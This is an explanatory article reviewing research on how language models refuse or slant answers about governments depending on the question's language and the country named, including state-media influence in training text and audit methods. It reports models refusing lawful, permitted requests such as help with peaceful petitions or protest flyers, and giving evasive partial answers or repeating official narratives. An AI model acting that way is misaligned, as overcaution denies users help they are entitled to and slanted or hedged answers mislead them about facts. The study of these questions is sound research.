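The English prompts in this experiment separate the language of the question from the language of the answer. Switching the question from Chinese to English cut refusals from 9,835 to 4,505 for answers in Traditional characters, and from 7,850 to 4,236 for answers in Simplified characters.

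The language of the question can therefore affect refusals even when the language of the answer stays the same. GPT-4o was an exception, refusing slightly more often when asked in English. The fall in refusals was especially large for dissidents, and part of it may simply reflect trouble recognising names. In English, a Chinese name appears in Latin letters, and the same spelling can stand for many different names. A model that recognises a dissident's name in Chinese characters may not recognise it in English, and may describe someone else or invent a biography instead of refusing.

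When the questions were in English, six of the seven models gave significantly more opinionated answers in Traditional characters, compared with four when the questions were in Chinese. The English questions were identical apart from the instruction about the script, so the difference between those answers must come from the script. How opinionated an answer is therefore seems to depend more on its script than on the language of the question, which seems to matter more for whether the model answers at all.

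The design leaves out English answers, both to Chinese questions and to English ones. Including all four combinations would let researchers measure the effect of the question's language for each answer language, and the effect of the answer's language for each question language. They would also need to check that the model answers in the language and script requested. Llama failed to answer in Chinese characters 975 times when told to use Traditional ones, often writing Chinese in Latin letters instead, but only 22 times when told to use Simplified. This probably explains why the comparison of its refusals in the two scripts has a p-value of about 10⁻⁹² even though the counts are only 178 and 161.

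### The same request in three places

Comparing Chinese and American models, as Pan and Xu did, leaves many possible causes for any difference between them, and the result can depend on which models are included. When Liu and colleagues compared the two groups on political and other harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics disappeared once the researchers dropped two of the more permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They therefore ran another experiment, giving each model the same request and changing only the place named in it.

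One prompt, for example, asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful sit-in about the government's campus-speech guidelines. The sit-in takes place in Chongqing and Changsha, in Boston and Denver, or in the invented towns of Mapleton and Springdale. Only the city names and the description of the government change. The invented towns help show whether a model reacts to China in particular or to any named place.

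The experiment covers 18 topics, including pensions, voter ID and press registration. For each topic, the user either wants to organise other people or wants to write something alone, and either supports or opposes the government's policy. With three places, this makes 216 political prompts. Another 12 prompts concern non-political activities such as a charity book drive. The researchers put all of them to ten models in English, with these refusal rates for the political prompts:

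| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For the Chinese models, naming China instead of a foreign democracy raised the refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Each model received otherwise identical requests, so neither its general caution nor the nature of the activity can explain the increase. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels for the same petition in Chinese cities.

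All four Chinese models refused more often when the request named China, but the gap varied. DeepSeek refused 90.3% of the requests about China and 11.1% of those about foreign democracies. Doubao, from ByteDance, refused 98.6% and 61.1%. Doubao's gap is smaller because it refused many more of the requests about foreign democracies than DeepSeek did, though it also refused more of those about China.

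### Organising in support of the government

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chinese models' answers to the English prompts. The table gives refusal rates averaged over the three kinds of place.

| The user's aim | Supports the policy | Opposes the policy |
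|---|---|---|
| To write something alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| To organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help organising people raised the refusal rate more than opposing the government did. The models refused more than half the requests to organise people in the government's favour, so the refusals didn't only protect it from criticism. The effect of organising varied by company, raising Doubao's refusal rate by 49 percentage points but making almost no difference to DeepSeek's.

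The models also refused many requests for criticism that involved no organising. To test whether they could distinguish such criticism from organising, the researchers asked the Chinese models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four correctly classified individual criticism as not involving mobilisation 95.2% of the time, so failure to distinguish the two can't explain why these models refused so many of those requests. Doubao declined to classify requests about political organising in China in 61 of 72 attempts, but declined only once for all the other political requests.

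The American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, and China's rules for AI services are unlikely to be the reason. The reason may instead be the user's safety, since organising a protest is more dangerous in Chongqing than in Boston. The Chinese models' increase was about 39 points larger, so safety is unlikely to explain all of it if it affects both groups similarly. Because every foreign country in the experiment is a democracy, the results can't show whether the models would refuse as often when asked about a protest in Minsk or Riyadh.

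### The same experiment in Chinese

The researchers then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Organising still raised the refusal rate by about 29 points, close to the 27 points in English. But the effect of naming China shrank from 62 points to 18. (The researchers put the reduction at 42 points, apparently using a slightly different estimate.)

This reduction is an adjusted language gap, with the requests about foreign countries as the control set:

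(refusals about China − refusals about foreign countries, in Chinese) − (the same difference in English)

= (language gap for requests about China) − (language gap for requests about foreign countries)

Its value is about −42 points, meaning that switching to Chinese lowered refusals about China relative to refusals about other countries. Most people would expect the opposite from Chinese models.

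The gap alone doesn't show which refusal rate changed. If the rate for China fell from 86% to 44% while the rate for foreign countries stayed at 24%, the gap would shrink from 62 points to 20. It would shrink by the same amount if the rate for China stayed at 86% and the rate for foreign countries rose from 24% to 66%. Only in the first case would the models be more open about China, so an audit should publish the separate rates as well as the gap.

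### From refusals to partial answers

Liu and colleagues classified 2% of the political answers in English and 23% of those in Chinese as deflections, meaning hedged or evasive answers that still provided part of what the user wanted. If a model only sent the user to official channels and gave no help, they counted the answer as a refusal.

For questions in Chinese, counting these partial answers as failures to help raised the effect of naming China from 18 points to 32. For questions in English, where partial answers were rare, the effect stayed at about 62 points. The shift to partial answers therefore explains only about a third of the difference between the languages, which fell from about 44 points to about 30.

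One possible reason for the rest is that a request in Chinese seems to come from someone in China, so a model becomes more careful even about a petition in Boston. This would resemble the case in which DeepSeek's R1 declined to discuss Donald Trump's dispute with Harvard when asked in Chinese. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The 23% figure is uncertain because partial answers are hard to recognise. Two AI reviewers labelled 3,436 English answers from all ten models. They nearly always agreed on refusals, but one labelled 383 answers "partial" and the other only 30, with just five answers in common. The researchers have since settled the disagreements over the English answers, but not yet those over the Chinese ones.

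Even the reviewer who used the label more often applied it to only 11% of the English answers, so the rise to 23% is probably real. The other finding, that naming China matters less in Chinese, is more secure. Settling the disagreements over the English answers changed the effect of naming China by only 3.5 points, and a change of that size in Chinese would leave most of the difference between the languages.

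### What an audit misses if it counts only refusals

Suppose a model gives these answers to the same 100 political requests in each language. The numbers are invented, but the shares of partial answers match those Liu and colleagues found.

| Answer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 40 |
| Partial help | 2 | 23 |
| Full help | 38 | 37 |

Users get full help almost equally often in the two languages, but an audit that counts only refusals would show the model as 20 points more open in Chinese. A user who receives half a plan may not realise that anything is missing, and so may not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

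Counting every partial answer as a failure would be misleading, since a user may find a hedged answer useful. It is better to report refusals, partial answers and full answers separately for each combination of query language and subject country. If a conclusion about the language gap holds whether or not partial answers count as help, it doesn't depend on how they are counted. Because partial answers are hard to classify, human coders should spend most of their time on them rather than on obvious refusals.

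### Ten governments, one language

The Oversight Board's March 2026 study kept the language fixed and varied the country. It covered five restrictive places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board asked ten models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each place: a high office, a named person, an institution and the government as a whole.

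The overall refusal rates, 34% for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones, hide large differences between models, including two from the same company:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
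| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, partly because ten places are a small sample. The Board also counted as refusals any flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral, so its rates aren't directly comparable with counts of open refusals.

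The gap did not extend to every kind of request. The models refused 41% of the Board's requests for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether to support a leader, for both groups of places. They refused more than 90% of requests for material about violence, again for both groups. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks. This fits the Chinese models' greater reluctance to help people organise, although the Board did not set out to test it.

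Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other permissive places. (Some of the other models' rates in the same table contradict the report's text, apparently because of swapped labels, but Claude's rates are consistent.) Taiwanese law can't explain those refusals. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive.

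The Board used only English because models are better at some languages than others, and those differences in ability could have been mistaken for an effect of the country. That was sensible for its purpose, but it means the study provides evidence about the effect of the subject country and not about language gaps.

### Criticism of the Board's study, and its replies

Some of the criticism concerns the Oversight Board. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* describes the study as part of an attempt by the Board to broaden its influence. Meta funds the Board through a trust, and the Board tested one of Meta's models. The Board replies that Meta does not control the trust and had no role in the research, and that an outside firm reviewed the work. The results show little sign of favouritism, since Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had one of the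 larger gaps.

The main uncertainty is the cause. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) welcomes the study as evidence of a real problem, in contrast to the US Federal Trade Commission's mostly hypothetical worries about companies distorting their models' answers. But Calvert stresses that nobody knows whether companies are giving in to governments. The Board lists training text, post-training and companies' concerns about legal risk as possible causes. The Associated Press was still seeking AI companies' responses when it reported the study in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026).

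In a follow-up article, the Oversight Board argues that the link between restrictive laws and refusals is a concern whatever the cause. The refusals do deprive users of help either way. But the Board also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests. Those disclosures would reveal little if the models learned to refuse from their training text.

The Board's main example is also a poor match for its flyer prompt. The Board warns that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against events in China or Saudi Arabia might not get help with their materials, but the prompt begins "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country whose authorities the flyer criticises. A model could reasonably assume that the user will hand out the flyer in Riyadh, where they could be arrested for it.

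The models' answers to another question suggest that this danger was a factor. When they advised against joining a protest in a restrictive place, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Stated reasons are weak evidence, but researchers could easily test this explanation by requesting the same flyer about the Saudi government for a rally in Riyadh and for one in Brisbane, in both English and Arabic. If the model refused only for Riyadh, concern for the user's safety would be a likely reason. If it also refused for Brisbane, but only in Arabic, the next step would be to investigate the effect of the question's language.

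## Measuring slant between paired answers, and tracing it to training text

If a model describes the Saudi government in both English and Arabic, a count of refusals shows no gap, but one description may be much more favourable than the other. Deciding which of two answers is more favourable is easier than scoring a single answer for slant, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would contain. Social scientists have used this method on commercial models, then trained a model to test whether training on state-controlled media could cause the differences they found.

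### How a paired comparison works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot describes Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, more favourably in Russian than in English. They take these steps:

1. Ask the same question in both languages.
2. Translate the Russian answer into English and the English answer into Russian. This gives two versions of the pair, one entirely in each language.
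3. Put the two answers in random order, because a judge model may prefer whichever comes first.
4. Ask several judge models which answer reflects more positively on Lukashenko.
5. Repeat this for many questions and calculate the share of verdicts in which the Russian answer wins.

A share of 0.5 means no difference, the result judges would produce by tossing a coin. With six judges and two versions, each question gets 12 verdicts. If nine favour the Russian answer, the question scores 0.75.

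Translating in both directions reduces the error from machine translation, which may soften an answer's tone. Only the Russian answer is machine-translated in the English version of the pair, and only the English answer is in the Russian version. Averaging the scores from the two versions cancels this error if translation softens tone equally in both directions, but it doesn't remove the judges' own inconsistency across languages.

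The share measures how consistently one language wins, but not how large the difference between the answers is. If every Russian answer matched the English one except for an extra compliment, the share could be close to 1. If six in ten Russian answers denied the mass arrests in Minsk and the rest matched the English ones, the share would be about 0.8, even though this second set of answers would mislead readers far more. Researchers therefore need to publish examples of the answers along with the shares.

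### Looking for state media in training data

The largest study to use this method is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It combines six studies, five of them about China. The researchers wanted to know whether governments that control their own media also influence language models, even those of foreign companies.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for training, for documents that share five-word sequences with Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news the state scripts and other material it curates. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, a rate roughly 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

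Many of the matching pages may not come from official sites. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who blocked only the websites of state newspapers would miss much of this phrasing.

OpenAI and Anthropic could have filtered this text out, so finding it in an open collection doesn't prove that they trained on it. In the second study, the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed 3–10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. Newer models complete considerably more of the state-media phrases, but they also complete more of the general ones, so the increase doesn't show that their training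 data contains a larger share of state media.

This is good evidence that the phrases appeared in the models' training data, but weaker evidence of how much state media the data contained, because official slogans are formulaic and a model could learn them from a few sources or from critics who quote them. A model that has learned a slogan also won't necessarily repeat it when someone asks about Chinese politics.

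### Adding state media to a model's training

In the third study, researchers tested cause and effect directly by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with public weights, on additional documents. They chose this model because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

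Researchers trained separate copies of a model on three kinds of text: scripted state media, other state-controlled media, and general web text from CulturaX. They then compared each copy's answers with those of a baseline model trained on none of these extra documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the baseline to nearly 80% of the Chinese prompts about China. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted documents called China a democracy and praised its socialist system.

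*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so the 80% figure overstates what scripted media contributed. Part of the change may come from training on more Chinese text of any kind. A better comparison is between the copy trained on scripted media and the one trained on general web text. The scripted copy gave more favourable answers, so the content of the text matters as well as its language. This comparison could understate the effect, since the general web text also contains some state media.

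The experiment also helps explain why a language gap can arise. The extra training affected answers most when the researchers asked in Chinese, but it also affected answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. Languages that share characters also share many tokens, the fragments into which models split text. A model trained on a lot of Chinese state media should therefore give answers that favour the Chinese government in both Chinese and English, but more so in Chinese.

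An experiment like this can show that state media can change a model's answers, because the researchers chose which text each copy received. It doesn't measure how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more. In a commercial model, state media is mixed with a vast amount of other text, and post-training follows.

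### Asking commercial models in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models on different text, so the researchers checked whether these models show the gap that the experiment predicts. They asked four models, all since replaced, the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in both languages. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the answer in Chinese was more favourable.

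| Model | Share favouring the Chinese answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models'. A bias toward the judge's own company's style shouldn't affect the result much, because both answers in each pair come from the same model, but shared political assumptions still could. The researchers therefore also had nine people compare answers without knowing which language each had come from. These people found the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time.

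Researchers who write their own questions may choose ones that exaggerate the gap, so Waight and colleagues also used questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They found the same pattern.

These audits show that the gap exists in commercial models, but they don't identify its cause. A company might have trained its model to avoid criticising governments in Chinese, or its training for balanced answers might have worked better in English. The audits also change the language of the question and the answer together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. They support the training-text explanation mainly because the earlier studies had already shown that the text was available, that the models' training data probably included some of it, and that such text can produce this kind of gap.

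### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries with controlled media. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. Most of the text in these languages probably comes from people living under one government. This rule excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, whose speakers are spread across many countries.

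The researchers put 6,051 prompts about these countries' leaders and institutions to the four models, in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than those in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, and those in the local language were sometimes slightly more critical. A general tendency to be more positive in every language except English can't explain this pattern.

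A correlation across countries can't show that media control causes the slant, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Turkmenistan, for example, has little press freedom, but there is also little text in Turkmen. A model trained on so little Turkmen text may give a vague answer about the president in that language. If its English answer lists specific abuses, the judges will rate the Turkmen one as more favourable, even if the training data contained no Turkmen propaganda.

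Two further tests would help separate these explanations. One is to ask about Norway's government in Turkmen. If those answers were also more favorable than the English ones, the model's weak Turkmen would be a likely reason. The other is to test languages that have little training text but are spoken where the press is free, such as Icelandic. If Icelandic answers about Iceland's government were no more favorable than English ones, a shortage of text would be a poor explanation for the Turkmen result.

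Even if media control causes the slant, state media may be only part of the reason. Governments that control newspapers often punish bloggers and protesters too, so critical text is missing and favourable text is plentiful. An index of press freedom can't separate these two effects. Measuring how much state media each language's web data contains would be more direct. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) makes this easier by collecting 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. In Uyghur, for example, state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data. The case for state media as a cause would be stronger if slant rose with this share among countries with equally restricted media.

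Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies proves the claim on its own. They also have no evidence that governments set out to influence language models. A government that censors its newspapers to control its own citizens could affect foreign chatbots without intending to.

### The results for newer models

Because the paper spent almost a year and a half in review, the researchers repeated their audits on much newer models and put the results on a website. The comparison between Chinese and English covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

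According to the website's *Model Audit*, all nine models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The researchers used 828 prompts about six countries and a panel of six judge models. The website's error bars treat the verdicts as independent. Grouping the verdicts by prompt makes the standard errors about 30% larger but doesn't change the conclusion.

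The models also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Chinese state media generally covers both governments favourably, so training text could explain this. But the models might also be more polite about every government in Chinese, so the prompts about other countries are a useful control.

The relationship with press freedom also holds in the newer models, where the researchers report a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom score and the share of comparisons in which the local-language answer was more favourable. A value of −1 would mean the countries fell exactly on a straight line. A correlation this strong is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations, such as the amount of text in each language.

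It is harder to tell whether slant has grown since the paper's audits, because the researchers changed both the judges and the models and began leaving out refusals. A higher share for a newer model could come from any of these changes.

Two of the researchers have financial interests in AI-related companies, and one of them accepted a job at Google DeepMind after the journal accepted the paper. The team has published its data and code, so others can check the results or repeat the analysis with different judges.

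### What happens when a model refuses in one language

A paired comparison needs two answers, but in the original paper the researchers sent refusals to the judge like any other response. The judge usually rates a refusal as less favourable to the government than a real answer, because the refusal contains nothing positive about it. If a model refused to discuss Xi Jinping in Chinese but criticised him mildly in English, the judge might rate the English answer as more favourable, even though the refusal may have protected him from criticism.

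For the website, the researchers left out every prompt that the model refused in either language. This keeps refusal separate from slant, but the remaining prompts are a selected sample. The model may refuse the most sensitive questions, where its answers might differ most between languages.

The size of the problem depends on the model. In the comparison across countries, *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates of 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. Suppose the local-language answer wins a share *s* of the remaining comparisons, and the model refused a share *r* of all the prompts. If the model had answered everything, the overall share would lie between

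(1 − r) × s and (1 − r) × s + r

The lower limit assumes that the local-language answer would have lost all the missing comparisons, and the upper limit that it would have won them all. With an invented share of 0.70 for both models, the ranges would be:

| Model | Prompts left out | Possible overall share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.6% | 0.46 to 0.80 |

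The missing prompts hardly matter for GPT-5.5, but answers to them could make DeepSeek's gap much larger or turn it into a small gap in the opposite direction. These extremes are unlikely, but asking more questions of the same kind would not narrow the range, because DeepSeek would probably refuse a third of those too.

Leaving out refusals can also distort comparisons between countries. Some models often refuse to discuss foreign leaders on the grounds that they don't interfere in other countries' affairs. If they refuse more often for some countries than others, each country's result is based on a different set of questions. The refusal detector searches only for Chinese and English phrases, so it could miss a refusal in Vietnamese unless it searches a translation.

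Researchers should report how often the model refused only in English, only in the other language, and in both, then give the share for the remaining pairs. They should also repeat the analysis with refusals included. If the conclusion changes, it depends on how they treat refusals as well as on slant.

### When the answers are slanted in both languages

Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss a slant that the answers share. On prompts about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer won only 59% of the comparisons, close to an even split, because its English answers already favour the Chinese government strongly. In English, for example, it described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

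To detect this, the researchers also compared different models' answers in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* treats each combination of model and language as a player in a tournament, with 18 players for the nine models. Each model's answers face those of two other models in the same language, and its Chinese answers also face its own English ones. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams, to put all the players on one scale. It gives each player a strength, so that

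probability that A is more favourable than B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Two invented models show why the scale is useful. An average player has a strength of 1.

| | Strength in Chinese | Strength in English | Share favouring the Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 33 | 48 / 81 = 0.59 |
| Model B | 2 | 0.5 | 2 / 2.5 = 0.80 |

Model B has the larger language gap, but Model A is far more favourable to China in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro resembles Model A. It ranked as the most pro-China model in both languages, and it would give the more favourable answer in about 98% of comparisons with an average model, based on odds about 40 times the average model's.

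Other Chinese chatbots show a similar pattern. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three that gave nearly the same official answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. All three praised China's system as superior to Western democracy.

The tournament can't show whether an average player is neutral. If every model became more favourable to China by the same amount, the rankings would stay the same. Detecting that shift requires a standard outside the models.

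### Counting official narratives

One such standard is a list of false or misleading official claims. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, checked how often models' answers agreed with such claims from the Chinese Communist Party. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test had 190 open-ended questions. Overall, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate official narratives as American models did.

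DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the misleading claims in 5% of cases in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek was thus more slanted than its American rivals even in English, and its slant more than doubled in Chinese. A paired comparison would combine these two differences.

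CAISI later ran an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The low Spanish and Arabic rates suggest that the problem is specific to Chinese and not a weakness in every language except English. Because the questions changed, these percentages aren't comparable with those for DeepSeek V3.1.

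NIST calls this a measure of censorship, but it mainly measures slant. A refusal doesn't count as agreeing with a talking point, so a model that refused every question could score zero. The agency also had a political reason to emphasise the contrast. In its release on DeepSeek, the American commerce secretary said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the figures wrong, but tests by researchers in other countries are a useful check.

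The German company Aleph Alpha published such a test in September 2026, with 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China. It classified each answer as balanced, evasive, a refusal or a repetition of the Communist Party's position. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six Chinese models gave balanced answers 17–41% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to foreign models, so it has a commercial interest in Chinese models scoring worse.

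Jarvis AI reports one rate for each model and doesn't compare languages. A good overall rate can hide a serious problem in one language, as *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) shows. The study collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese. Mistral Medium, another model from the French company Mistral, denied that there were camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 Chinese answers, but in none of the ten answers in French and English. This is strong evidence of a gap on that subject, but not of how the model answers other questions in Chinese.

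Aleph Alpha's test also suggests another way slant could enter a model. Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model, followed the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha links this to the model's later training, in which about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. That is only about 0.04% of the examples, so it would be surprising if they alone had such a large effect. Retraining the model without them would show whether they did.

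### Whether a model should adapt to its readers

Some differences between languages are reasonable. A Japanese speaker who asks about pensions probably wants to know about Japan's system, and a reader in Beijing may need less background on the Communist Party than one in Boston. A model's English answer also reflects the views of people who write in English, so making answers in every other language match it could spread American assumptions instead of removing bias.

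Some tests build these assumptions into their scoring. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) rates answers in several languages from −1 to +1. It states its assumption openly, counting an answer as pro-China if it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models changed their position on Taiwan's sovereignty between Chinese and English. Only GPT-4o mini scored ten out of ten in both languages. That score depends on what the researchers consider the right answer to a disputed question, but a change of position can be measured without deciding which answer is right.

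China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) distinguishes between correcting a cultural bias and training a model to serve the party-state's political needs. Its example is CMMLU, a Chinese test for language models. Questions on Chinese literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules check whether a model knows the country, but the test also has a section on "security study". A user in Shanghai benefits from a model that knows Chinese traffic rules, but it is mainly the government that benefits when a model adopts its position on Xinjiang.

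The argument for adaptation also assumes that a language identifies the reader's country and that people there share the official view. Both assumptions can be wrong, since Chinese speakers live in Taiwan, Singapore and Canada as well as mainland China, and many on the mainland disagree with their government. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, which may follow local norms or local law. Following local norms may give readers what they want, but some laws may be intended to prevent that.

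A practical rule is that a model may change its examples, terms and background for different readers, but should not change or leave out central facts. It can explain the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen at greater length in Chinese, as long as it also says that troops killed protesters. A paired comparison shows only which answer is more favourable, so researchers also need to check each pair against a list of facts. A more favourable Chinese answer may be acceptable if it includes every fact, but not if it is more favourable because it omits the deaths.

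### How developers have responded

Osmonbekov asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about Waight and colleagues' research and the Oversight Board's study. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not respond. Anthropic has reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness. A high score on such a test doesn't rule out a language gap, because a model can treat opposing parties equally in English and still favour a government in another language.

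*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an attempt to remove slant from the training text of a model meant to serve European languages more equally. The developers blocked websites known for disinformation in any language, then filtered Russian text further by topic. They argue that Russian web pages on subjects such as LGBT rights tend to give a single view because the law suppresses the alternatives. On this argument, a model that copied the balance of opinion online would reflect Russia's laws rather than what Russians think.

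Filtering by topic can also remove text by Russian writers who criticise the government. The model may then have to rely on what it learned about these subjects in other languages. Developers also have to decide which governments' propaganda to remove. Comparing the Russian answers of two small models, one trained with the filter and one without, would show how much the filter reduces slant and which facts it removes.

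## Locating the difference in training, filters or the interface

Outsiders can rarely train two versions of a commercial model to find out what causes a language gap, but they can test the same model in several places. If a gap appears in the company's app but not in a copy of the model running on a private computer, the cause is probably something the company added around the model. This comparison is possible only for models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1. For ChatGPT or Claude, researchers can compare only the app with the API.

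### Comparing a local copy, the API and the app

A local copy of a model has no company filters, and the researchers write the system prompt themselves. Any remaining difference between languages comes from the weights or the researchers' own settings. The API adds whatever filters and hidden instructions the company applies to outside programs. The app may also add its own system prompt, web search, the user's history and software that removes text from the screen.

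Suppose a model's adjusted language gap is 6 points in a local copy, 9 through the API and 20 in the app. Then

gap added by the API = 9 − 6 = 3 points

gap added by the app = 20 − 9 = 11 points

These figures measure how much the gap grows at each stage, but not how much each part of the system would restrict on its own. A filter may add nothing to the refusal rate because it blocks only questions that the model would refuse anyway. If the company retrained the model to answer those questions, the filter would still block them.

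| Comparison | What it can isolate | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy and API | Filters and instructions that the API adds | The two may run different versions of the model |
| API and app | The app's system prompt, web search and on-screen deletions | The app may use a different model, and its system prompt is usually secret |
| Local copies from before and after post-training | The effect of post-training | A model without post-training may continue a question instead of answering it |
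| Visible reasoning and final answer | Information the model wrote down but left out of its answer | The reasoning may not show why the model left it out |

The first two comparisons work best when the versions match. This is easier with local models because researchers can keep an exact copy, as *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) points out, whereas the model behind an API can change. An open-weight model rented through a hosting company doesn't have the same advantage. In an audit of Moonshot's Kimi K3, Anzen Research warns that some of its refusal figures measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

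Hidden system prompts are harder to deal with. In a pilot experiment for *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), a psychological study, GPT-4o refused so often through the API that the researchers could not use their control data. It hardly ever refused on ChatGPT's website, and they guessed that the website's system prompt made the model more helpful, but they had no way to check.

It is also hard to predict whether the chat interface or the API will be more cautious. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. The differences were smaller for ChatGPT-5, and its chat version showed more negative behaviour than the API. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than through the interface. By contrast,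 Lipphardt and colleagues found the web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT more restrictive, though their local and online figures for DeepSeek conflict.

The first three studies didn't compare languages. If a route raises refusals by the same amount in every language, the gap between languages doesn't change. An audit therefore needs to test both languages through both routes.

### R1 outside DeepSeek's own service

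Naseh and colleagues tested whether R1's restrictions are part of the model itself. They wanted prompts that R1 withholds answers to but other models don't. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also withheld answers to about 83% of them. Many asked for something harmful and merely mentioned China. The researchers therefore built their own set:

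1. They collected 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, using an archive kept by the news organisation China Digital Times, and drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects.
2. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these subjects. The researchers also searched Twitter and Reddit for questions that people had asked.
3. They dropped any prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe or harmful.
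4. They put the remaining prompts to R1 and kept the roughly 10,030 on which it withheld a real answer.

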